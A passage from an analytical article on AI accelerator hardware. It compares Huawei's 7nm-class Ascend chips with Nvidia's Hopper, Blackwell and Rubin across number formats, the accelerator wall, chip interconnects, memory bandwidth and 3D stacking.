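The B200 column assumes the same doubling for each halving of the bits. The Ascend 950 is a useful check because its two compute dies together have about as much silicon as one A100. Huawei's ratings for it fall between the two estimates, closer to the higher one. The redesign therefore looks feasible, at least for peak speed.

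The redesigned chip would still be well behind Nvidia's current products. In 4-bit arithmetic, a B200 die would be 1.9 to 3.6 times as fast, and a package with two of them would be 3.8 to 7.2 times as fast. Nvidia's ratings for Rubin work out to 50,000 4-bit TFLOP/s per package when running models, which is 21 to 40 times the redesigned chip's speed.

A 7nm designer could close some of that gap by specialising further in 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin's 4-bit rating is 12.5 times its 16-bit rating, while the estimates above assume a factor of only 4. A 7nm chip that gave up more 16-bit speed might therefore beat even the optimistic 4-bit estimate, but it would be less useful for work that needs higher precision.

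Dylan Patel said that designers can carry some architectural improvements back to 7nm, but that some of what Nvidia does in Rubin would be impossible there even on a new chip. He did not say which features. He also said that differences in arithmetic, memory and networking compound, so the gap in delivered speed would be wider than the gap in peak speed.

Huang objected to the engineering work involved. He told Dwarkesh Patel that each generation also involves new packaging, number formats and system design, which Nvidia would have to redo for the old node. But he said he would return to 7nm "in a heartbeat" if capacity stopped growing. This supports the second premise, since it implies that he considers the redesign possible but a poor use of engineers who could be working on a newer node.

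Davies and Sankaralingam say that developing a new chip is manageable and typically takes about 18 months. The two views are compatible because Nvidia would have to take engineers away from more profitable products, whereas Huawei has no newer node to assign its engineers to.

### The accelerator wall

A designer who stays on one node can make the first redesign, but each later one has to find further savings in the same number of transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, tried to measure how long such savings last. They collected data sheets for 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs, and used them to model how fast or efficient a chip should be given only its node, size, clock speed and power limit. They then compared the model with the actual improvement in specialised chips:

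specialisation return = total gain / gain from physical properties

For chips that mine Bitcoin, speed per unit of area rose by a factor of 510. In the model, better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a specialisation return of about 1.7 (510/307). The factor of 307 can also include gains from larger dies and higher power, not just from newer nodes.

| Application | Total gain in speed | Specialisation return |
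|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on custom chips | 510× per unit of area | 1.7× |
| Video decoding on custom chips | up to 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
| Computer games on GPUs | about 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | about 9–24× | up to 6× |

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that a 16nm GPU generation used its transistors about as well as a 65nm generation had. The first designs on a new node often used them less well than the last designs on the old one, but performance on this measure recovered as engineers learned to use the new process. A company that stays on one node for years should get some of the benefit of this learning.

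The largest gains from specialisation came when an application moved to a new type of chip. Custom Bitcoin-mining chips ended up about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as an ordinary processor, but after the switch to custom chips, most further progress came from better transistors. Nvidia made a similar one-time change when it adapted graphics chips to neural networks.

The returns flatten because designers can arrange a given calculation on a fixed amount of hardware in only a limited number of ways. They can remove parts the calculation does not need, but can remove each part only once. They can split the work among more parallel units, but that takes more transistors. They can also build circuits for particular steps, and the extreme case is a table that stores the answer to every possible input. The table's size doubles with each additional input bit, so multiplying two 16-bit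 numbers would take a table of more than four billion entries.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff simulated these techniques on 16 applications, from encryption to machine learning. Most of the gain in speed came from parallel units, and most of the gain in energy efficiency from newer nodes. Both gains depend on transistors. The "wall" is reached when the transistor budget stops growing and designers have used up most of the other savings.

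"The Accelerator Wall" treats 5nm as the last node and estimates how much accelerators could still improve by then. For GPU graphics, it estimates a further speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times. TSMC has since moved to 3nm and 2nm, so companies with access to its factories have not reached that limit. A company confined to 7nm-class processes is much closer to it, because the number of transistors it can fit on a die has almost stopped growing.

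AI was a partial exception in 2019. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that recent innovations were still improving the returns from specialising chips for deep learning. Their data covered only four years of image-recognition designs, and they expected these returns to level off too as the field matured.

Nvidia's later chips fit that expectation if the number format stays fixed. Dividing the B200's 7.2-fold gain over the A100 by the 3.9-fold rise in transistors and TSMC's claimed 1.15-fold gain in speed leaves a specialisation return of about 1.6, at the top of the range for computer games. This only approximates their method, since it ignores the B200's higher power limit.

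Other evidence supports this. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating black holes, finds that the floating-point speed of GPUs doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2023, in line with their transistor counts. Dally's factor for complex instructions barely changed between his two breakdowns. By his figures, even removing all the overhead from Nvidia's first matrix instruction would save only slightly more than a fifth of its energy.

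Smaller number formats are the main exception. Moving from 16 bits to 4 multiplies the B200's return by another 4, to about 6.5, slightly more than the best result for image recognition in 2019. However, a designer can get this gain only once.

### Why little room remains below four bits

Each bit removed from a number format halves the number of bit patterns available to represent values. A 16-bit format has 65,536 patterns, an 8-bit format has 256, a 4-bit format has 16, a 2-bit format has four, and a 1-bit format has two. The 16 patterns in the usual FP4 format cover zero and the sizes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Developers make so few patterns usable by giving each small block of values a shared scale factor, which lets the patterns represent very large or very small numbers.

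The energy savings also get smaller. After multiplying two values, a chip adds the result to a running total, which needs more bits than the inputs to keep small errors from building up. The table below starts from Dally's 45nm figures for 16-bit arithmetic. Each time the number of bits is halved, it divides the multiplication energy by Dally's factor of four but keeps the running total at 16 bits.

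| Input format | Multiplication (pJ) | Addition (pJ) | Total (pJ) | Saving from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.50 | – |
| 8-bit | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 55% |
| 4-bit | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 31% |
| 2-bit | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 11% |

At four bits, addition already uses most of the energy, so reducing the energy used by multiplication would save little. The main benefit of two-bit values would be less data movement, because they would nearly halve both the memory needed to store a model and the data a chip has to fetch. That could help a chip with slow memory, but the loss of precision may require a larger model to reach the same quality.

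Huawei is working on precision as well as speed. Xu said that the company's 8-bit format, HiF8, is nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers, and that its planned 4-bit format, HiF4, is more precise than competing ones. If those claims are true, more models could use the small formats without losing quality, but the chip's peak speed would stay the same.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the best available test of what designers can do when the node hardly changes. Huawei's Xu said that mainland China would trail in process nodes for "a relatively long time" and that the company had to rely on the nodes it could get.

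Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. Its successor, the 910B, has one compute die, and the 910C joins two in one package. The table gives Huawei's ratings, together with Epoch AI's estimates of die sizes and nodes.

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | 960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Shipping | In mass production since early 2026 | Scheduled for late 2026 | Announced for 2027 |
| Node | 7nm-class, many dies from TSMC | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+3 | SMIC N+3 |
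| Compute dies | 2 × 665 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² | Not announced |
| 8-bit TFLOP/s | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4-bit TFLOP/s | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute dies but different memory. Huawei designed the PR for reading a user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and the DT for training models and writing answers, which need faster memory. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of HBM led Huawei to use slower memory in the PR. It also thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect.

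Xu rated a system with 384 of the 910C chips at 300,000 TFLOP/s, or about 780 per chip. That is probably a 16-bit figure, since he presented 8-bit floating-point arithmetic as new in the 950. It works out to 0.59 TFLOP/s per square millimetre of compute die. If the 950 runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, which is typical, it reaches 0.63, only 6 percent more than the 910C.

In 4-bit arithmetic, the 950 reaches 2.5 TFLOP/s per square millimetre, more than four times the 910C's 16-bit figure. Almost all the gain in peak speed per unit of area therefore came from smaller number formats. Huawei also used some of the die for improvements that peak speed doesn't measure, such as faster links. Nvidia's step from Hopper to Blackwell followed a similar pattern.

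The roadmap depends increasingly on using more silicon. Xu promised to double computing power with the 960 and again with the 970, which is planned for late 2028. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same node as the 950, and the 970 to use a process only about 20 percent denser. Other changes would therefore have to provide a factor of about 3.3 of the fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970. Epoch AI expects most of that to come from larger dies and more dies per package.

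Huawei has since moved up the launch of the 960, which Xu had planned for the fourth quarter of 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of that year for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR. The memory figures in the table are for the 960DT and come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960DT's memory bandwidth is higher than the 8 TB/s implied by Xu's original plan.

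Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* that the 960PR will also have twice the expected 4-bit speed, which would be about 8,000 TFLOP/s if measured against the 2025 plan. A rise that large on the same node would suggest that Huawei, like Nvidia, is giving 4-bit arithmetic a bigger share of the chip, but Huawei has only announced the 960 so far.

Huawei's Ascend 950 is further along. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that customers in China could rent the chips from 30 September 2026, and customers abroad from 30 November. Epoch AI estimates that the 950's 8-bit speed is about half that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

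Several Chinese companies besides Huawei design their own AI chips. The research firm IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展*. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million and Chinese companies about 1.65 million. Huawei led the Chinese companies with 812,000, followed by Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon with about 116,000 each. Having more teams improves the chances of finding a better design, but several are building separate software, which divides the work of catching up with Nvidia.

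### The same gains on a newer node

Huawei has shown that a designer can greatly increase the rated output of a 7nm-class chip. But nearly any design gain that works at 7nm also works at 3nm. Smaller number formats and better matrix units and software are all available to Nvidia, which usually adopts them first. Dylan Patel made the same point about packaging, saying that whatever a company does with 7nm chips it can probably do with 3nm chips too.

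A company that is behind can narrow the performance gap by adopting design features its rival already has. In the smallest floating-point format each chip supports, Nvidia's B200 is about 11.5 times as fast as Huawei's 910C, while the B300, an improved Blackwell chip, is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950. Much of that reduction came from Huawei adopting 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell already had. Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027, though Huawei's faster schedule could reduce it.

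Once both companies use the same techniques, further design gains improve both companies' chips and leave the performance ratio unchanged. If a 7nm chip performs 2 units of work and a 3nm chip performs 8, an improvement that doubles both leaves the newer chip four times as fast and widens the difference from 6 units to 12. The older chip's higher output may be enough if Huang is right about a threshold, but it does not help a country keep pace with a rival unless the rival neglects the improvement or gains less from it.

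## Why it matters how much fits on one die or package

A large model runs on many chips at once, so comparing single dies leaves out the connections between them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, split a model across 160 GPUs to serve its users, according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Data moves more slowly between chips than within one, so the system's speed depends partly on how much of the work fits on one die, in one package or in one rack.

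### How much slower data moves between chips

The table shows how quickly data can move at each distance. The range for a single die is Dylan Patel's estimate. The figures for the H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, and those for separate racks come from *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The H200 is a Hopper chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory.

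| Path | Rate per GPU (TB/s) |
|---|---|
| Within a die | tens to hundreds |
| Between a package and its HBM | 4.8 (H200), 8 (B200) |
| Between packages in one scale-up domain | 0.45 (H200), 0.9 (B200) |
| Between racks | 0.05–0.1 |

Moving data farther also takes more energy, because sending a bit means charging a wire and a longer wire takes more charge. Data that leaves the package also needs circuits to combine many slow parallel signals into one fast stream, and more circuits at the other end to separate them again.

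Data sent between chips also takes time to start arriving. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) puts this delay at about a microsecond between neighbouring GPUs, even with the fastest protocol in Nvidia's communication software. A B200 could perform 4.5 billion 8-bit operations in that time.

### Splitting one layer over 2, 8 and 64 chips

A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. To produce text faster, engineers split every layer across several chips. Each chip then has fewer values to read and multiply, but the chips have to combine their partial results before the work can continue. Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer in a standard model and estimates that each one takes, on *N* chips,

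2 µs × (√*N* − 1)

The square root appears because engineers split each table of values along both dimensions, so each exchange involves only about √*N* chips. The factor of 2 comes from the two trips around a ring of chips, one to add up the results and one to distribute them.

Take a model with 70 billion values in 80 layers. In a 16-bit format, each layer occupies 1.75 GB, and a single H200 would need 365 microseconds to read it from memory. With about 200 users served at once, the arithmetic takes equally long, and the chip can do both at the same time. Splitting the layer gives these times:

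| Chips | Reading and arithmetic (µs) | Communication (µs) | Total (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 182.3 | 3.3 | 185.6 |
| 8 | 45.6 | 14.6 | 60.2 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 56.0 | 61.7 |

With 64 chips, communication takes ten times as long as the arithmetic, and the layer finishes slightly later than it would with eight. The layer finishes fastest with about 20 chips, taking 46 microseconds.

Suppose an older-node chip has a quarter of the H200's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Thirty-two of them match eight H200s in total arithmetic speed and bandwidth, but they take 83 microseconds per layer instead of 60 because more chips have to exchange results. The fastest group, with 51 chips, still takes 78 microseconds, so no number of the slower chips could serve each user as fast as eight H200s.

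That conclusion depends on the model and the network. Some models, such as Google's PaLM, process two parts of each layer in parallel, which can cut the exchanges from four to two. Matching eight H200s would then take 52 of the slower chips, still well above 32. Erdil also notes that large groups of chips would do better with a tree-shaped network than a ring.

A very fast network would remove most of the penalty. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in a group of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in a larger one. On those figures, the 32 slower chips take 50 microseconds and the eight H200s take 46. The study concludes that exchanges must take around a microsecond, or the system wastes its memory bandwidth.

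Neither calculation includes the time to transmit the data itself, which grows with the number of users. Both also describe serving a model. Training is less sensitive to these delays, and Erdil expects it to gain only a little from halving the number of exchanges.

### Hopper against Blackwell

Hopper and Blackwell are the best real test of these effects because they use almost the same node. Dylan Patel estimated a 20-fold gap between them when running DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 100 tokens a second per user. The Blackwell B200's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.3 times that of the Hopper H200. Patel said Blackwell's 4-bit circuits could not explain the gap because both models use 8-bit values. He was wrong about Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot distributes with 4-bit values.

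Readers can check the figure using his company's public benchmark, InferenceX. SemiAnalysis runs open models on many kinds of chip, with hardware and engineering help from Nvidia and AMD, and records how many tokens each chip processes at a given speed per user. A chip that serves more users at once processes more tokens in total but serves each user more slowly.

The table gives results for DeepSeek R1 in an 8-bit format, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in one scale-up domain. The other systems are servers with eight GPUs per domain.

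| Advantage of the GB200 NVL72, per chip | Lowest speed | Middle speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the H100 | 11× at 54 tokens/s | 26× at 77 | 32× at 100 |
| Over the H200 | 5.7× at 65 tokens/s | 6.4× at 99 | 5.0× at 133 |
| Over the B200 | 2.4× at 76 tokens/s | 3.6× at 120 | 1.1× at 164 |

At 100 tokens a second, Dylan Patel's figure of 20 times falls between the leads that SemiAnalysis reports for Blackwell, which are 32 times over the H100 and 6.4 times over the H200. The H100 and H200 are both Hopper chips, so Blackwell's lead over Hopper depends on which one it is compared with. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the improved Blackwell rack, the GB300 NVL72, has a slightly larger lead over the H200, of 5.6 to 7.3 times. Tom's Hardware reported that in Nvidia's own comparison on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the GB300 had up to five times the performance of Hopper.

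#### Why the H100 does so badly

At about 100 tokens a second, the H200 processes five times as many tokens as the H100, although the two have the same arithmetic speed. The likely reason is memory capacity. DeepSeek R1 takes up about 670 GB in an 8-bit format. Eight H100s with 80 GB each hold 640 GB, so the model has to be split across servers, which are connected by slow links. Eight H200s hold 1,128 GB, so it fits in one server. The H200's memory is also faster, but not nearly enough to explain a fivefold difference.

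Kimi K2.5 shows a milder version of this effect. The model needs about 500 GB when running. With room left for users' data, it fits on four B200s but needs eight H200s. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the B200's advantage to the smaller group of chips, which has less data to exchange.

#### What the larger domain contributes

The B200 and the GB200 NVL72 use the same generation of GPU, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of scale-up domain size. SemiAnalysis found that the larger domain multiplied each chip's output by 2.4 at 76 tokens a second and by 3.6 at 120.

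DeepSeek R1 benefits so much because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers can place different experts on different GPUs, but then every GPU has to send tokens to every other, which takes a lot of bandwidth. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, engineers can spread the experts over 32 GPUs in an NVL72 rack without leaving the fast network, compared with eight in a B200 server.

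Spreading one copy of a model across more GPUs reduces how much data each GPU has to read. Patel and colleagues explain that when 32 GPUs share one copy, each reads about 21 GB per step, for a total of 670 GB. Five separate eight-GPU servers each need their own copy, so together they read 3,350 GB per step.

The advantage almost disappears at 164 tokens a second. A system running at that speed can serve only a few users at a time, and they generate so little traffic that even the slower network has spare capacity. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that the advantage had already disappeared at 130 tokens a second.

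These results show roughly how much of the Blackwell rack's sixfold lead over the H200 comes from the B200 chip and how much from the larger domain. Interpolating between the H200's results suggests that, at 76 tokens a second, the chip contributes a factor of about 2.5 and the domain 2.4. At 120 tokens a second, the chip contributes 1.7 and the domain 3.6. The chip's contribution is close to its advantage in peak speed (2.3) or memory bandwidth (1.7), so the domain explains most of the difference between the specifications and the measured result.

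#### How far to trust the numbers

Software affects all these results. Patel and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the GB200 NVL72 was up to 55 times as fast as the H100 at 75 tokens a second, about twice the ratio now on the InferenceX site. At 116 tokens a second the ratio reached 98, but in that comparison Blackwell used 4-bit arithmetic and Hopper used 8-bit. Huang's "50 times" may have a similar origin. Converge Digest's *Blackwell Ultra Cuts Inference Token Costs by Up to 35x vs. Hopper* (2026) reports that the GB300 NVL72 has up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt.

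A larger domain does not always perform better, either. On MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, SemiAnalysis found that eight-GPU Blackwell servers outperformed the 72-GPU racks because the software that directs requests within the rack had become a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program called TileRT that brought a single B200 server to 500 tokens a second per user on GLM-5, about three times the speed of a GB300 NVL72 running the usual software.

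SemiAnalysis also warns that some comparisons are not fully equivalent. Many systems use separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, and some measurements of these systems divide the output by the number of chips in only one group.

The tests of Kimi K2.5 cannot confirm the factor of 20, because SemiAnalysis has a result at 103 tokens a second for the GB200 NVL72 but not for the H200, which reached at most 91 in a separate test. At a little over 60 tokens a second, the Blackwell rack processes about 13 times as many tokens per chip as the H200, partly because Blackwell can do 4-bit arithmetic and Hopper cannot. When both generations run the same 4-bit integer version of the model in eight-GPU servers, SemiAnalysis finds that the B200's advantage is only 1.6 to 1.9 times.

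#### What this means for older nodes

Nvidia multiplied the useful output of each chip by at least five in most of the DeepSeek tests, with hardly any change in the node. Much of that gain came from larger memories and a larger scale-up domain. Neither needs smaller transistors, so a company with 7nm chips could pursue both.

Accepting slower answers would also narrow the gap. The Blackwell rack's lead over the H100 shrinks from 32 times at 100 tokens a second to 11 times at 54. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five if it halved the speed. He doubts that many customers would want this, since a task that takes an AI agent hours would then take a day. A government that cared mainly about having the capability might accept the delay.

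### What a denser node adds

The same results also show why density matters. A denser node fits more transistors on each chip, so more of the work can be done without moving data between chips, which is inefficient.

Nvidia's Rubin, made on a 3nm process, has as many packages in its scale-up domain as Blackwell and as many dies in each package. Each package has 336 billion transistors, according to Jon Peddie Research, 1.6 times as many as the B200. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin is also about 1.6 times as fast as the GB200's chips in 16-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit speed per transistor is therefore about the same, and the gain comes from fitting more transistors into the package. In 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia concentrated its design effort, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast.

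In early DeepSeek R1 results from the cloud company CoreWeave, the Vera Rubin NVL72 processed about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 NVL72 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many near 200 (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). Rubin's memory is also 2.8 times as fast, so the process node does not account for the whole gain. Rubin's software was still immature, so its lead may grow.

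A designer using 7nm would have to spread the same circuits across many more dies. A Rubin package has about six times as many transistors as an A100, so a rack of 72 packages corresponds to about 450 A100-size dies. Connecting 450 dies as tightly as Nvidia connects 72 packages would be much harder. Better networking makes each transfer between dies faster and more energy-efficient, but it doesn't reduce the number of transfers as a denser node does.

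### Putting more dies in a package

Another way to avoid sending data between packages is to join more dies in one package, which is possible on any node. Blackwell and Huawei's 910C already have two dies, and Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 with four. Dylan Patel said communication between the two dies in a Blackwell package is slower than within one die, but far better than between separate packages.

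Heat limits how much silicon can go in one package. A speaker on Sequoia's June 2026 podcast *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* said that large chips have long drawn at most about one watt per square millimetre of silicon. More silicon in a package therefore means more heat to remove from one place, and he expects Rubin Ultra to draw about 4,000 watts.

A larger package also leaves each die with less outer edge, where the connections to memory and other packages sit. A die of the maximum size, 26 by 33 mm, has a perimeter of 118 mm. The table shows how much of that perimeter remains free when several dies form a rectangle.

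| Arrangement | Outer edge of the group (mm) | Outer edge per die (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| One die | 118 | 118 |
| Two dies, long sides joined | 170 | 85 |
| Four dies, two by two | 236 | 59 |
| 25 dies, five by five | 590 | 24 |

Placing the dies in a row leaves more edge free. Four dies joined at their short sides would keep an average of 79 mm each, but data would have to pass through the two middle dies to get from one end to the other.

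Tesla went much further with Dojo, a wafer-sized package that contained 25 chips. In a five-by-five square, the nine inner chips have no outer edge. Dojo had no HBM, which Dylan Patel named as one of the design's drawbacks. He still thinks it is probably the best chip ever made for convolutional neural networks, an older type used mainly for images. These networks have fewer stored values than language models and reuse them more often, so they depend less on external memory. Dojo did poorly on transformers, the networks used in today's language models. Tesla cancelled the project and later restarted it.

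### Keeping the model on the die

Cerebras and Groq, two American chip companies, avoid external memory by storing a model's values in SRAM, the fast memory on the die. Cerebras leaves a wafer whole instead of cutting it into dies, so signals can cross it without leaving the silicon. Groq built its original chip on a 14nm process, two generations behind 7nm in density, and connected many of these chips together.

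Keeping a model in on-chip SRAM works very well when the model fits. Specbranch's *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* (2024) explains that a chip holding a whole small model only has to bring in new data, while a chip running a large model has to keep fetching the model itself. But few large models fit, because SRAM takes up far more space than HBM for the same amount of data.

Davies and colleagues modelled hypothetical chips of each kind:

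| Design | Memory | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One die with HBM | 96 GB | 4 |
| One die with SRAM only | 0.5 GB | 117 |
| A wafer of 25 dies with SRAM only | 11 GB | 2,250 |

The SRAM die reads its memory 29 times as fast as the HBM design but holds less than a hundredth as much. DeepSeek R1 alone would fill about 1,300 such dies. Users' conversations also have to be stored, and they can take up as much memory as the model. For Meta's Llama 405B, 32 users with long conversations need about 500 GB beyond the model itself.

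Communication between chips then offsets much of the benefit of faster memory. The study estimates that a system with 128 HBM chips could generate at most about 750 tokens a second per user with Llama 405B. Faster memory, whether SRAM or advanced DRAM, raises that to between 1,500 and 2,800, a much smaller gain than the increase in bandwidth. Designs with DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, produce more tokens per dollar and per watt than designs with SRAM. The researchers work for Nvidia, which sells HBM-based chips, but the capacity problem does not depend on their assumptions.

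In the podcast, Dylan Patel similarly called Cerebras very good at fast answers but doubted that its chips could handle a model of more than ten trillion values with very long conversations. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia had simulated wafer-size and Dojo-style designs and found them worse than its own, though he said a large change in workload could alter the result. Nvidia does see a use for SRAM chips alongside its GPUs, and now offers racks of Groq 3 LPX hardware to work with Vera Rubin on very large models.

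SRAM-based designs lose less than others by staying on an older node, because TSMC's SRAM cells have shrunk little since 7nm. A 7nm die can hold nearly 80 percent as much SRAM as a 3nm die of the same size, but only about a third as much logic. However, SRAM-based designs need hundreds or thousands of dies for each large model, which makes them a poor fit for a country whose main shortage is advanced wafers.

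### Why memory needs the edge of the die

Most designers therefore rely on memory outside the die, and its speed depends on how many connections fit along the die's edge. Dylan Patel worked through the sum for the HBM4 in Rubin. One stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge and has 2,048 connections, each of which carries about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion / 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 TB/s

Ordinary DDR5 memory, the kind in personal computers, fits 64 or at most 128 connections into the same space. At 8 billion bits a second each, 128 connections give

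128 × 8 billion / 8 ≈ 0.13 TB/s

HBM thus provides about 20 times as much bandwidth for the same length of edge. Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s equals that of eight or nine such stacks. With DDR5 along the same edge, Rubin would get about 1.1 TB/s, and its arithmetic circuits would be idle most of the time.

A wafer of ordinary DRAM, such as DDR5, holds three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI companies could switch to DDR5 and accept slower answers. Dylan Patel replied that bandwidth per wafer matters more than bits per wafer. A chip with plenty of slow memory could store more users' conversations, but it would take too long to read them.

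The edge limit is the same on every node, since a 7nm die can be as large as a 3nm one. An older-node chip can therefore match a newer one in memory bandwidth if its maker can get equally good HBM. Huawei's planned 960DT, for example, would have 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the B200's 8 TB/s, although it would do 8-bit arithmetic less than half as fast.

On any node, a designer who runs out of room for connections along the edge of the die can still use its flat face, which has room for far more. Dylan Patel expects chipmakers to start placing memory directly on top of the processor within a few years, which he said would make bandwidth "explode".

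## Stacking older chips on top of one another

3D stacking bonds dies on top of one another so that signals travel vertically over short distances. It appeals to a company limited to older factories because each square millimetre of a package can hold more transistors than a single printed layer can. The dies also connect across their whole faces instead of along their edges. Huawei's long-term plan for doing without EUV machines is based on stacking, and in September 2026 the company launched a phone with its first stacked chip.

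### What goes on top of what

Some designs put memory on logic. Ahmad and Wagner cite AMD's V-Cache, which places a die of SRAM above or below a processor. Other designs move supporting circuits underneath. In AMD's MI350X, an AI accelerator, the upper dies do the arithmetic, while the lower ones hold cache, outside connections and capacitors that steady the power supply. The most difficult designs put logic on logic, splitting the computing circuits themselves between two layers.

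The British company Graphcore's 2022 Bow processor was close to a controlled experiment in power circuitry. It used the same 7nm TSMC process as its predecessor and almost the same design, but TSMC bonded a second wafer to the first. The second wafer held only capacitors, which store charge close to the transistors. When many transistors switch at once, the voltage dips, and designers normally run the clock more slowly to leave a safety margin. The capacitors made these dips smaller, so Bow could run faster.

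Graphcore claimed that Bow delivered up to 40 percent more performance and 16 percent better energy efficiency, which implies about 21 percent more power (1.40/1.16). For comparison, TSMC promises 15 percent more speed at the same power for the move from 7nm to 5nm. Stacking therefore improved Bow a lot without a new node, but it added capacitors rather than computing transistors, and a designer can make that addition only once.

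### How two layers become one chip

The layers in HBM connect through microbumps, which are tiny balls of solder. Epoch AI explains that microbumps are too large and too sparse to connect a block of logic split between dies. Hybrid bonding joins dies without solder. The factory polishes two surfaces flat, aligns them and presses them together so that their copper pads fuse. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias then carry power and signals through the silicon to the package.

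The pitch of the pads determines how many connections fit. Huawei's first stacked chip has a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026), which gives

(1,000 / 1.5)² ≈ 444,000 connections per square millimetre

A die of 121 square millimetres therefore has about 54 million connections, close to Huawei's figure of 50 million. Only 10 to 15 percent of them carry signals, and most of the others distribute power. That still leaves at least 5 million signal connections between the two layers, compared with 2,048 for a whole stack of HBM4.

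Huawei wants to reduce the pad pitch to 0.72 micrometres within three years to match the pitch of the top layer of wires on its dies. If the pads are farther apart than the wires, the wires have to spread out to reach them, which adds back some of the wire length that stacking saves.

### The Tau Scaling Law

He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, announced the company's plan at an IEEE circuits conference in Shanghai on 25 May 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei's 'chip queen' unveils Tau Scaling Law*. In the accompanying paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He (2026) argues that engineers should measure progress in time instead of transistor size. Depending on the level of the system, τ (tau) is the time needed for a transistor to switch, a signal to cross a circuit, a chip to fetch data, or a data centre to pass a message. These times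 range from trillionths of a second to seconds.

The law itself is a simple formula:

τ (next generation) = τ (this generation) / α

He Tingbo puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving cars and up to 10 for AI systems. A formula whose main term varies this much predicts very little, so it works better as a statement of priorities than as a law. The chip analyst Dan Hutcheson wrote that "there's little new here" (Hutcheson, 2026, *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*). Ahmad and Wagner point out that other companies call the same approach system-technology co-optimization.

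Huawei applies the idea to a single chip with a method it calls LogicFolding, which splits a slow path across two stacked layers so that a short vertical connection replaces a long horizontal wire. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path, and much of the delay on that path comes from wires. A wire's resistance and its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage) both grow with its length, so its delay grows with the square of the length unless designers break it up with amplifiers called buffers. Buffers reduce the delay but take up space and use energy.

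Shorter wires also save energy directly, but they can save more by letting signals arrive early. The designer can then raise the clock speed or lower the voltage, which makes transistors slower but more efficient. Huawei reports that LogicFolding shortened the wires on one representative core by about 30 percent and removed more than half the buffers that distribute the clock signal.

### What "equivalent to 1.4nm" counts

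Huawei aims to reach the transistor density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. It calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in all the layers by the area of one layer, so adding a second layer can nearly double the density without shrinking the transistors.

Its formula also gives higher numbers than the usual one. Huawei counts two transistors for each slot that is one gate pitch wide and one standard circuit cell high. In SMIC's N+3 process, Ahmad and Wagner measured those dimensions at 57 nm and 228 nm, so the formula gives

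2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million transistors per square millimetre

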